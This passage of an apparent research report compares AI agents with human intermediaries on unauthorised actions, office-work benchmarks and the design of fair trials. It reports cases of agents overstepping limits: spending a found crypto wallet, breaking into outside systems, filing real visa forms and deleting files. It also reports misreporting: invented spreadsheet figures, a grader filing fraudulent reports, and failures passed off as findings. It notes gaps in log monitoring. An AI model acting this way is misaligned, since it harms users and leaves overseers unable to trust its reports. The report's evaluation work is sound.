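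One OpenAI case is closer to the work of an intermediary because it involved a payment. On June 26, a model in a test found details of a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, and used the money to complete its task. OpenAI discovered this in September, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The model's written reasoning at the time included a doubt about whether it had permission, but dismissed it, partly on the grounds that the funds were "effectively abandoned". A doubt recorded in a log does not help the wallet's owner if nobody reads the log, so it should not count as the agent reporting itself.

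Logs can be searched later for unauthorised actions, whereas nobody could search the conversations of 96,000 insurance brokers in the same way. After finding that Claude had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed.

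But these searches can miss incidents. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set of transcripts that included a January incident, which Anthropic identified only in August. Forlini reports that an automated grader at OpenAI did not consistently flag an agent's break-in at a government website, and that another grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own findings. The user of an AI agent also depends on the company to search its logs and disclose what it finds.

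Disclosure has so far been largely voluntary. OpenAI began publishing cases of unauthorised actions by agents under its own framework in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October, a White House task force demanded that companies disclose unauthorised behaviour by agents immediately and called this "not optional" (Cross, 2026, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*). The demand followed the disclosure that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department after practice websites failed to load.

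### Five measures of accountability

An evaluator can compare the accountability of human intermediaries and AI agents with five measures. The table shows what evidence exists for each.

| Measure | Human intermediaries | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks | Confirmed complaints about brokers, but no rate per task | Rates from a few tests, but none from consumers' tasks |
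| Share the agent reports itself | No published figures | No published figures |
| Time to detection | Accounts of late discovery, but no average | Dates for a few incidents in companies' own tests |
| Share reversed | No published figures | No published figures |
| Share of the loss repaid | Some settlement amounts, but not the losses behind them | No published figures |

The number of unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks is the only measure with much data for both AI agents and human intermediaries, but the available rates are not comparable. There were 299,604 complaints about brokers in 2025, or about 16 for every 1,000 of the 19 million people with marketplace plans in February 2026. This rate is very rough because it leaves out people who never noticed an unauthorised action, and because the 19 million include people in state marketplaces and people who enrolled without a broker.

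The rates for AI agents depend even more on what evaluators count. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or 209 per 1,000. The UK's AI Security Institute had asked the model, which had internet access and ran without its usual safeguards, to break into a simulated network. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found four serious incidents. The first rate is about 25 million times the second. Neither predicts what would happen when a family asks an agent to rebook a flight, because the first comes from an unusually risky task and the second counts only the worst cases in a huge and varied collection.

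The broker figures are counts of people and the Anthropic figures are counts of responses or transcripts, so an evaluator would have to convert both to tasks to compare them. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarizes Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. A completion is a single model response, and a task may need many. If a task took 50 responses and each had an independent 0.01 percent chance of a violation, about 5 tasks in 1,000 would contain at least one violation.

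**The share the agent reports itself** is the fraction of unauthorised actions found by an independent check that the agent told the principal about without being asked. The broker cases suggest that dishonest intermediaries report almost none. Honest ones who make mistakes may report many, but nobody has counted. For AI agents, the closest evidence is the misconduct towards users that Pan and colleagues found in negotiations, but they did not measure how often agents admitted to exceeding their permission.

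**Time to detection** is how long the principal, or someone responsible for the agent, takes to find out about an unauthorised action. An average of known cases is misleading because it leaves out undetected ones. Suppose a test includes 20 unauthorised actions. The principal finds eight within a day and four more within a month, but never finds the other eight. The median for the 12 known cases is less than a day, yet 40 percent of the actions remain undetected. Evaluators should instead report the share of all unauthorised actions detected within a day, a month and a year.

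**The share reversed** is the proportion of unauthorised actions after which the principal gets back to where they started. This depends partly on how quickly someone notices the action. American airlines generally have to let customers cancel a new booking without charge for 24 hours if the flight is at least a week away, so an agent that reports a mistaken booking within an hour may save its user the whole fare. Some harm is permanent even if the action is undone, since a patient may miss treatment before a broker's switch of their health plan is corrected.

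**The share of the loss repaid** is the measure for actions that can't be reversed. Settlements in financial advisers' misconduct records show that some clients get money back, but not what fraction of their losses. For AI agents, companies' terms give the maximum they say they will pay, which may differ from what they pay in practice.

An evaluator can combine some of these measures into the loss that clients are left with:

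unrecovered loss per 1,000 tasks = unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks × average loss × (1 − share of loss recovered)

Suppose travel agents exceed their permission 10 times in 1,000 bookings, at an average cost of $400, and clients recover 80 percent of the money. Suppose also that an AI agent does so 4 times in 1,000, at the same average cost, but its users recover 10 percent.

travel agents: 10 × $400 × 0.2 = $800

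AI agent: 4 × $400 × 0.9 = $1,440

The AI agent takes unauthorised actions less than half as often as the human professional, but still costs its users more. Its provider could make it the better choice by promising to refund half of any loss from these actions, which would reduce their cost to users to $800 or less.

Evaluators can measure the first two quantities in a simulated account, where they have a complete record of what the agent did and what it told the user. To measure reversal and repayment, researchers will need AI companies to publish the number of tasks their agents perform, the complaints they confirm and the refunds they pay. CMS already counts confirmed complaints about brokers, but it would also have to record refunds before researchers could compare brokers with agents.

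## Office and assistant work: direct comparisons with paid professionals

Several research teams have given the same office tasks to AI agents and to paid people, whereas GAO's tax preparers and DAPLab's AI agents worked on different returns. Most of these office tasks produce a file, such as a spreadsheet, a report or a set of slides. Estate agents and financial advisers produce similar files, but they also deal with clients, sellers and insurers, and the tests mostly leave out that part of the job.

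### Blind comparisons with experienced professionals

OpenAI built GDPval to compare AI models with people on paid work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used it to test seven models against professionals from 44 occupations, including estate agents, personal financial advisers and concierges.

To create a task, a professional turned a piece of their own work into a written request, attached any files it needed and supplied a finished version of the work. Other professionals reviewed each task five times on average, and the task's writer revised it between reviews. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the main results come from 220 of them, five for each occupation. The average task in this smaller set takes a professional nearly seven hours.

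Graders from the same occupation then read the request and ranked two or more finished files without knowing who or what had made them. Each comparison took over an hour. Every model did each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt.

A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred its file to the professional's. A comparison is a tie if the grader preferred neither. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, with wins or ties in 47.6 percent of comparisons.

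A win rate measures preference, so it doesn't show whether either file was good enough to use. A model that slightly improved on the professional's work in 90 of 100 tasks and did the other 10 very badly would have a win rate of 90 percent. Appearance also affected the win rate. Claude Opus 4.1 was especially good at formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was especially good at accuracy, which probably matters more to someone comparing insurance policies. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its formatting and gave it better tools, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

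Graders agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time. Some may also have guessed which files came from AI, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

GDPval sets a demanding professional baseline. OpenAI required at least four years' experience, interviewed the candidates and paid them well, and those it chose had worked in their occupations for 14 years on average. Their work was also reviewed five times. A client who picks an estate agent from a sign in a window may get someone much less experienced, whose work is not reviewed this thoroughly. A model that loses to GDPval's professionals could therefore still match the person a client would hire.

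GDPval can't settle how models compare with professionals in any single occupation, because its smaller set has only five tasks for each. Patwardhan and colleagues found that some occupations had low win rates for every model, while in others several models came close to the professionals. But if a model did better than the professionals on three of an occupation's five tasks, the exact 95 percent interval for its success rate on similar tasks would run from about 15 to 95 percent. Repeated attempts and extra graders make each task's score more reliable, but they don't add tasks.

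The researchers also asked new professional graders how bad GPT-5's losing files were. The graders rated about half "acceptable but subpar" and preferred GPT-5's file in 23 percent of cases. They rated about 29 percent bad or catastrophic. Roughly 3 percent of the losing files were catastrophic, a category that covers insulting a customer or recommending fraud. GPT-5 lost about six comparisons in ten, so roughly 2 in 100 of all its files would be catastrophic.

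Justified Posteriors, an economics newsletter, reports a presumption that people make catastrophic errors much less often than AI models. That is plausible for GDPval's carefully chosen professionals, but Patwardhan and colleagues published severity ratings only for GPT-5's files. The presumption is less obvious for ordinary intermediaries. Several of the tax preparers GAO visited in 2006 told clients that reporting cash income was up to them, and a strict grader might call that recommending fraud.

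### The cost of checking the work

GPT-5 finished a task about 90 times faster than a professional, but somebody still has to check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time needed if a professional reviews the model's file and does the task again from scratch whenever the file isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

A professional took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review one. GPT-5 took about 4 minutes, and the researchers used a win rate of 39 percent for it:

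4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The saving is therefore about 11 percent. With GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5 percent, the same procedure would take about 464 minutes, an hour longer than doing the work without AI. The procedure saves time only if the win rate is above roughly 28 percent, because running the model and reviewing its output together take 28 percent as long as doing the task without AI.

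This calculation counts every file that loses to the professional's as unusable, although about half the ratings of GPT-5's losing files were "acceptable but subpar". A client with modest needs could therefore save much more. But the reviewers were professionals. Someone who hires a financial adviser because they can't judge investments can't do the 109-minute review themselves, so they must pay about $86 for a review, by GDPval's estimate, or accept the AI agent's work unchecked.

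### Freelancers and agents on the same 16 tasks

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, recorded how people and AI agents worked, as well as what they produced, on 16 tasks such as checking attendance records, predicting stock prices and designing a logo. They hired three qualified freelancers through Upwork for each task, 48 in total. They gave the same tasks to ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of OpenHands, an open-source agent, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4. Programs then checked each worker's progress at several points.

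The agents took 88.6 percent less time than the freelancers, but their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower. The agents still took 88.3 percent less time on tasks that both completed successfully, so their speed advantage did not come from giving up early.

Freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average. The two OpenHands agents, the only ones whose costs the researchers could estimate, cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude. At these prices, an agent could fail much more often than freelancers and still cost less per successful task. For example, if freelancers succeeded on 80 percent of tasks and the Claude-based agent on 40 percent, each successful task would cost about $31 from the freelancers and $6 from the agent.

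That comparison assumes the client can recognize and discard failed work, which wasn't always easy. One agent couldn't read the numbers in scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without telling the user. Another had trouble reading company reports the user supplied and searched for versions online instead. A client who pays suppliers from a spreadsheet of invented numbers could lose far more than the $22 saved on the fee.

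These models dated from 2025 or earlier and were especially poor at interpreting images by current standards. Newer models also seem less likely to misrepresent what they can do. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model made misleading claims about its abilities in 4.2 percent of cases in an internal test, compared with 12.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement gives no human figure, and freelancers who have taken on too much may also overstate what they can do.

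### Larger projects and newer models

The same year's models did far worse on complete freelance projects. In 2025 Scale AI reported results from the Remote Labor Index, a set of real projects that people had been paid to do. Manus, the best agent, produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of them. Among the failed submissions, 45.6 percent were too poor for a client to accept, and 35.7 percent were incomplete or damaged, such as a video that stopped partway through.

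The difference between 2.5 and 47.6 percent comes partly from the choice of tasks. GDPval's requests are self-contained and state exactly what the professional wants. Its win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell as tasks got longer. A test is therefore more useful to someone deciding whether to delegate if its jobs are about as long and difficult as their own. Both scores are also old. OpenAI's models went from a win rate of 12.5 percent with GPT-4o to 39 percent with GPT-5, so current models would very probably do better than 47.6 percent.

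OpenAI did not publish a GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, as the news site EconoTimes (2026) points out. Its announcement instead includes newer tests of office work, such as AutomationBench, where GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 percent, up from 18.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is strong evidence of progress between models, but OpenAI gives no professional's score for comparison.

Some recent benchmarks use professionals to write and check the tasks but don't score professionals' work as a baseline. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 480 tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. Gemini 3 Flash did best, meeting every requirement in 24 percent of attempts. Other experts did 96 of the tasks from scratch, which exposed minor faults in about 10 percent of them and showed that the work took less time than the task writers had estimated.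 The researchers used these attempts to check the tasks and did not produce a human score to compare with the 24 percent. Experts who had not seen the requirements might also have missed some of them.

Benchmarks may also move away from intermediaries' work. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) leave real estate and insurance out of *GDPx* because they expect AI to earn its first trillion dollars in fields like chip design and finance. The best model scored 12 percent on their tasks, but that score is weak evidence of whether it could compare two home insurance policies.

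### Employee standards and contractor standards

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether six models could do its staff's jobs by giving them 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, received about as much background as a new employee would, and got one attempt without help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

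The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected or sent back each of these pieces of work if a colleague had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' responses so tightly that 22 percent of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, which would make the report unusable even if it met most of the other requirements.

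Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that, again, none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

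The same analysis therefore failed when compared with an employee's work but passed when compared with a contractor's. An organization that would otherwise pay a contractor could reasonably use the AI agent, while one with an employee available should not. Many organizations face the choice between an AI agent and a contractor. In a 2026 survey by Epoch AI, one in five workers said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor.

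Hong and colleagues' results also depend on which tasks they kept in the test. They removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If an evaluator drops each task that AI masters, models will keep failing the remaining tasks, no matter how much of the original job they can do. The finding that no model passed any task is good evidence about the harder parts of Epoch's work, but it doesn't show how much of the whole job AI can do.

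The employee standard is also a list of requirements, and Epoch did not score its employees' own work against it. A good researcher's first draft may fall short, but a manager will return that draft with comments, whereas the models had only one attempt. To find out how far behind the models are, Epoch would have to score its employees' first drafts too, without telling the graders who wrote them.

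The choice of pass mark can affect a comparison's result as much as the choice of professional. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study that scored AI's work from 1 to 9. In late 2025, models reached 7, meaning usable without edits, on about 65 percent of tasks. Their chance of reaching 9, or "superior", did not exceed 50 percent at any task length. Someone who needs a polite letter to a landlord would be satisfied with a 7, so an evaluation with a pass mark of 9 would be of little use to them.

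### Professionals who use AI

The people in *AppSci-Bench* had a coding assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model used by the AI system they competed against. The comparison therefore roughly measures what a person adds to the model, not how well a person works without it.

The participants and the AI system each had to build AI agents for seven business tasks. The table gives the scores out of 100. The AI system's scores are averages over three successful attempts.

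| What the agent had to do | Lower human score | Higher human score | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check supplier invoices | 99 | 99 | 72 |
| Summarize customer calls | 45 | 74 | 64 |
| Find breaches of company policy | 43 | 66 | 35 |
| Make slides | 43 | 64 | 70 |
| Serve airline customers | 56 | 68 | 61 |
| Answer questions from sales records | 51 | 70 | 65 |
| Serve bank customers | 9 | 21 | 9 |
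| **Average** | **49** | **66** | **54** |

On average, the AI system did better than the weaker person and worse than the stronger one. Two people per task are too few to show which was more typical. An evaluator who had recruited only one person per task could have found the AI system better or worse than the human, depending on who was recruited.

Many professionals already use AI. In Wang and colleagues' study, where freelancers could use any tools they liked, about a quarter of the 48 recorded sessions involved AI. Most of these freelancers used it for particular steps, such as getting design ideas, and worked 24.3 percent faster than those who used no AI. The rest gave it the whole task and were 17.7 percent slower, partly because they had to check and correct its work. The slower group accounts for only about three sessions, and Wang and colleagues suggest that its members may have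 been less skilled to begin with.

There is a good case for letting the professionals in the baseline use AI. A client who hires a bookkeeper gets work done with the bookkeeper's usual tools, such as spreadsheets. Suppose an AI agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right, a professional without AI gets 75 and the same professional with AI gets 90. The agent does better than the unaided professional, but a client who replaces a professional who uses AI with the agent will have ten more tasks done wrong.

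The objection is that the baseline then changes with each new model, so the results soon go out of date. It also becomes harder to tell whether the professional contributes anything. Adding a person does not always help, as when the caseworkers rejected correct suggestions about food stamps. If a professional with AI gets only 78 of the 100 tasks right, the client would do better to use the agent directly.

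There is a stronger case for letting professionals use their normal tools when a study is meant to inform decisions about delegation, because clients buy work done with those tools. A smaller group working without AI would still help show where the difference comes from. Mystery-shopping audits already cover AI use because the tester buys the professional's usual service, but the tester may not learn whether AI did the work. This matters because a professional who uses the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes, and the professional's approval would then give the client little extra protection.

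### Vague requests and other people

Clients often give human assistants incomplete requests. The parent in the cancelled-flight example might write "get us to the wedding" and forget to mention the noon deadline. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's requests to 42 percent of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The researchers did not report how well professionals did with the shorter requests, so it isn't clear how much of this loss a client would avoid by hiring a person.

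*AppSci-Bench* compared how well people and AI models drew out requirements from a simulated business user, who described the task in general terms and revealed details only when asked. People drew out 83 percent of the requirements, compared with 65 percent for Claude Opus 5, the best model.

Asking more questions might not be enough to close the gap in results. Systems that drew out more requirements tended to score higher, but mostly because stronger models were better at both asking and building. Among models of similar strength, the relationship was weak, and it was slightly negative in two of the three groups.

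OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. An assistant should behave this way, but the announcement only gives examples and doesn't compare the model with people.

GDPval also excludes tasks that require people to communicate with each other. Vidgen and colleagues gave their agents email and chat, but they turned off web search and supplied every necessary file, so the agents never had to get a document from a slow supplier. A speaker on Justified Posteriors argues that much office work is social coordination, which AI can't take over just by producing reports and slides. The argument is stronger for a project manager than for a travel agent, since software can bargain with other software, as AI agents did when they traded goods at Anthropic. That trading doesn't show how well AI can persuade a hotel manager to waive a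 cancellation fee.

### Conflicts of interest and repair

In these comparisons, neither the human nor the AI agent had a reason to favor anyone other than the client. The people also knew that someone would examine their work, and Wang and colleagues recorded their screens and keystrokes. The comparisons therefore measure what professionals can do rather than what they usually do for clients. Estate agents in such a test would probably work nearly as hard as the Chicago agents did when selling their own homes, so the professional baseline would be higher than the service most sellers get.

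The only pressure in these tests came from the client. In *AppSci-Bench*, some simulated users were impatient or asked the AI system to cut corners. The systems mostly held firm when users argued with them, but they complied every time a user asked them to skip validation, the step that catches mistakes. A human assistant who wants to keep a client might do the same, so the useful figure would be the difference between how often AI systems and human assistants comply.

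The tests also end when the worker hands over the file. A client who finds a wrong total in a freelancer's spreadsheet can send it back, refuse to pay or leave a bad review, but GDPval would record only that the file lost the comparison. An AI agent can correct a spreadsheet in minutes, perhaps many times faster than a freelancer who has moved on to another job. However, the client has to notice the error first, and the corrected version may contain a new one.

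Some mistakes, such as deleting a file, can't be fixed by asking for another draft. Vidgen and colleagues found that agents deleted files in 36 of 30,720 attempts (about 1.2 per 1,000), although no task called for it. GPT-5.2 accounted for 21 of these, about 5.5 per 1,000 of its own attempts. Human assistants also delete files by accident. A company may have backups, but a private person may have only one copy of a tax file. Evaluators could test how agents and human assistants respond by reporting the loss to them and recording whether they restore the file, admit that they deleted it, or recreate it from memory and say nothing.

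### Human assistants' error rates

None of these comparisons measures how often human personal assistants, or virtual assistants who do the same work remotely, make mistakes on everyday errands such as booking a dinner, moving a dental appointment or returning a parcel. The freelancers in Wang and colleagues' study are the nearest group, but the researchers chose them for their experience in skills like data analysis and design. Their success at building a website can't be used to predict how often an assistant books a restaurant for the wrong date.

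An audit could measure human assistants' error rate fairly cheaply. Testers would ask assistants from several services to book a table for six on a given evening, and would forward a guest's message that mentions, near the end, that she uses a wheelchair. A booking would count as correct only if it had the right date, the right number of people and wheelchair access. If 10 of 100 assistants made an error, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate would be about 5 to 18 percent. That would be precise enough to tell whether an AI agent with a 30 percent error rate was worse than the assistants, but not whether one with a 12 percent error rate was.

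Testing only a first errand would put human assistants at a disadvantage, because much of their value comes from knowing the client. After six months, a good assistant remembers without a reminder that a guest uses a wheelchair. An AI agent with access to old messages might remember this too, or might wrongly assume that the guest is coming to every dinner. To compare them fairly, testers would have to work with both for several weeks and introduce the most important facts in the early errands.

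## How to test an agent, a professional and a user on the same task

GAO tested tax preparers but not taxpayers. Langston and colleagues tested chatbots and Medicare members but no counselors, and Patwardhan and colleagues compared AI models with professionals but not with clients who do the work themselves. A trial could instead give the same cases to people working alone, to professionals and to an AI agent, with each group forming one arm of the trial. An optional fourth arm could test professionals who use AI.

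The trial needs the user-alone arm even for a task that most people pay someone to do. Suppose professionals and the agent each make a serious error in 20 percent of cases. If users alone do so in 40 percent, both kinds of help reduce errors. If users alone also do so in 20 percent, the agent has only matched a service that wasn't reducing errors. The US Food and Drug Administration makes a similar point in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). If an established drug has no effect in a trial, a new drug that does equally well has not been shown to work. Drug researchers often have to leave out an untreated group because withholding an effective treatment would be unethical. An evaluator can include users working alone, because mistakes on a practice tax return harm nobody.

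The fourth arm would measure how professionals perform with access to AI, which most AI tests ignore. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the usual focus on what AI can do autonomously, and *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) proposes "centaur evaluations" of people working with AI. The professionals in this arm should decide when to use AI, as they would for a paying client. Players in a bargaining game in *Choose Your Agent* had the same choice, so the study measured the value of having access to the AI.

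### What human baselines leave out

Human baselines in AI research are often too weak for this kind of comparison. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 of them against a checklist in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to reliably measure how people and AI differ.

Many evaluations have no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports on tests in which AI models answer questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without saying how many people had taken part. Companies that already use agents often make no comparison either. In a survey for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), only 38.7 percent of respondents compared their agents with an alternative such as existing software or human workers.

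How people are tested can change whether a model beats them. Kang and colleagues gave people the same 960 questions about images under different conditions and compared their scores with those of 20 models. Thirteen models beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, but only six beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. An evaluator could create the same confusion by testing one Medicare counselor from memory and another with the plan's website open, without reporting the difference.

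*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI's chemical and biological dangers, lists details about human participants that would also suit reports on delegated tasks. Under the standard, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers without a human baseline have to explain why. For professional intermediaries, evaluators should also report the fees, the hours worked and the share of those approached who turned the work down.

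### Choosing cases and professionals

The evaluator should first define the tasks the result will apply to, such as federal tax returns for self-employed people earning under $100,000. The evaluator should then take a random sample of real requests for these tasks and change the names and other identifying details.

Benchmark designers usually prefer hard cases. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on errands that involve 35 simulated services, including email, calendars and payments. A task qualified only if a strong AI model, chosen at random, failed it without help. The best agent succeeded 70.0 percent of the time. Selecting tasks this way is sensible for telling strong agents apart, but the resulting score doesn't show how often an ordinary errand succeeds. Human assistants who took the same test would have an unfair advantage, because the designers removed tasks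 that were easy for AI but not those that are easy for people.

Professionals should also be a random sample of those a client could hire. An office's chance of selection should be proportional to its number of clients. Otherwise, an office with 20 clients will count as much as one with 500.

Some studies deliberately choose a stronger comparison group. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with skilled analysts at working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The analysts came from the top performers in an earlier study of 48 people. Matching them is impressive, but someone who picks an analyst from a directory will usually get a weaker one.

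The evaluator should report how much professionals vary as well as their average. An average error rate of 20 percent could mean that every professional gets 20 percent of cases wrong, or that half get 5 percent wrong and the other half 35 percent. In the second situation, a client with a reliable recommendation for a professional could do much better than the average.

### Information, tools and unspoken facts

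Every arm should get the same facts, deadline and spending limit. Doria and colleagues also matched the tools, so the agents couldn't run the programs they studied because the human analysts hadn't been able to. That makes sense in a study of skill, but a study of services should give each arm the tools it would normally have, such as the booking system for a travel agent and web search for the AI agent.

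Each case also needs facts that the client reveals only when asked, because current agents often fail to ask. In the *MultiVerse* tasks that required information from the user, the agent never asked for it in 29.5 percent of attempts. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile phones, the best agent obtained 44.3 percent of the information that it could get only by asking.

Evaluators should also count unnecessary questions, since these take up the client's time. The agents in *PersonaCUABench* (2026) asked 609 questions. Only 24 percent concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53 percent concerned one the user had already stated. Questions can also make the result worse. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant, and the simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024. All four attempts failed, although the agent had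 succeeded when it was given the original request and asked nothing.

Who plays the client can affect the results as much as the script does. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people replace the simulated customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the people and gave more of their information at the start, which inflated the agent's success rate. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

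A difference of that size could decide whether an agent passes, so human testers should play the client in at least some of its runs. Reviewers found that the simulated client broke none of its instructions in 97 of 100 *MultiVerse* conversations, but that check isn't enough, because a real client may be vaguer or more impatient than the instructions specify.

### Scoring results by severity

Graders can often recognize AI writing, so an assistant should first copy the important content of each result into a standard form to keep the grading blind. A tax return could have one of five outcomes.

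| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct | Every important field is right |
| Minor error | A misspelled street name that changes nothing |
| Serious error | A wrong deduction that costs the client $800 |
| Critical failure | A return filed without the client's approval |
| No result | A preparer who never calls back, or an agent that stops partway |

The main failure rate should combine serious errors, critical failures and missing results. Leaving out missing results would make services that are accurate but hard to reach, like the Medicare counselors, look better than they are. The evaluator should still report each outcome separately.

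People who never use the help they are offered can also shrink the measured gap between professionals and the agent. Suppose that half the participants in each arm ignore the offer and file alone, with a 20 percent failure rate. Among the rest, professionals fail 10 percent of the time and the agent 20 percent. Across all participants, the failure rates are 15 and 20 percent, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. Drug researchers usually count everyone, which is cautious when they want to show that a treatment is better. The FDA warns that the same practice can wrongly make a treatment look no worse than another. An evaluator should publish the gap both for all participants and for those who used the help.

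Careless grading also hides differences. If graders get one outcome in five wrong at random, true failure rates of 20 and 30 percent would be measured as 32 and 38 percent, shrinking the gap from 10 percentage points to 6. These errors would make it harder for a company to show that its agent is better, but easier to show that its agent is not much worse.

Using a language model as the grader can bias the results. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that AI judges overestimated the accuracy of models that were less accurate than the judges, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. Human experts should therefore grade at least a sample of the work. Doria and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to grade 630 reports by AI agents, after comparing its grading with experts' grading on 96 human reports. People then checked 200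 of its decisions on the agents' reports.

### Adding a commission

The evaluator tests for a conflict of interest by running the agent twice on every case, once with a commission on an option that is worse for the client and once with no commission. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents in a similar way. It keeps the user's decision the same, changes the website's incentives and checks whether the agent still buys the best product for the user.

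Suppose an insurance agent advises on 400 cases in both versions, with these results:

| | Worse option without commission | Better option without commission |
|---|---|---|
| **Worse option with commission** | 60 | 30 |
| **Better option with commission** | 10 | 300 |

The agent recommends the worse option in 90 of 400 cases with the commission and in 70 without it, a difference of 5 percentage points. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI decision models, compares results on the same items with the exact McNemar test, which uses only the cases in which the result changed. Here the recommendation changed in 40 cases. In 30 of them the agent recommends the worse option only with the commission, and in 10 only without it. If the commission had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.2 percent of the time. An evaluator who treated the 800 runs as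 unrelated would put that figure at about 8 percent, and might wrongly dismiss the effect as noise.

The 60 cases in which the agent chose the worse option both times reflect a lack of competence or a bias that doesn't depend on the commission. The ten cases that changed in the other direction show that an agent can give different answers to the same case for no particular reason.

A human professional would recognize a repeated case, so the evaluator could give each case to two similar professionals and decide at random which one earns the commission. These pairs are less closely matched, so the professional arm would need more of them.

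The evaluator should also compare the questions the agent asks in each version. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to study how the choice of questions can favor a seller. An agent that earns a commission on a plan with good dental cover might ask about the client's teeth but not about her cardiologist. Its recommendation could then fit everything she said and still be wrong for her.

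### How many cases the trial needs

An ordinary statistical test checks for a difference between two groups, but a small trial may miss a real difference because it has too few participants or tasks. A non-inferiority test checks whether the agent is worse than the professional by less than a stated margin. The agent passes if even the least favorable end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is within that margin.

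Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* gives a formula for the number of cases in each arm. In terms of failure rates, in percent, it is:

n = 7.85 × [P × (100 − P) + A × (100 − A)] ÷ (M + P − A)²

P is the professional's true failure rate, A is the agent's, and M is the margin in percentage points. The number 7.85 comes from two common choices, a one-sided 2.5 percent level and 80 percent power. The level means that an agent worse than the professional by exactly the margin should pass no more than 2.5 percent of the time. The power means that an agent with the assumed failure rate should pass 80 percent of the time.

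| Professional's failure rate | Agent's failure rate | Margin | Cases per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10 points | 252 |
| 20% | 20% | 5 points | 1,005 |
| 20% | 20% | 2 points | 6,280 |
| 20% | 15% | 5 points | 226 |
| 20% | 22% | 5 points | 2,892 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed. With about 1,000 cases per arm and a 5-point margin, the agent passes if its measured failure rate is no more than about 1.5 points above the professional's. Most audits of intermediaries were far smaller. By the same formula, two arms of 19 cases each, the number of visits in GAO's audit, could rule out only differences of about 36 points or more. Two arms of 306 cases each, the number of attempts to reach Medicare counselors, could rule out differences of about 9 points or more.

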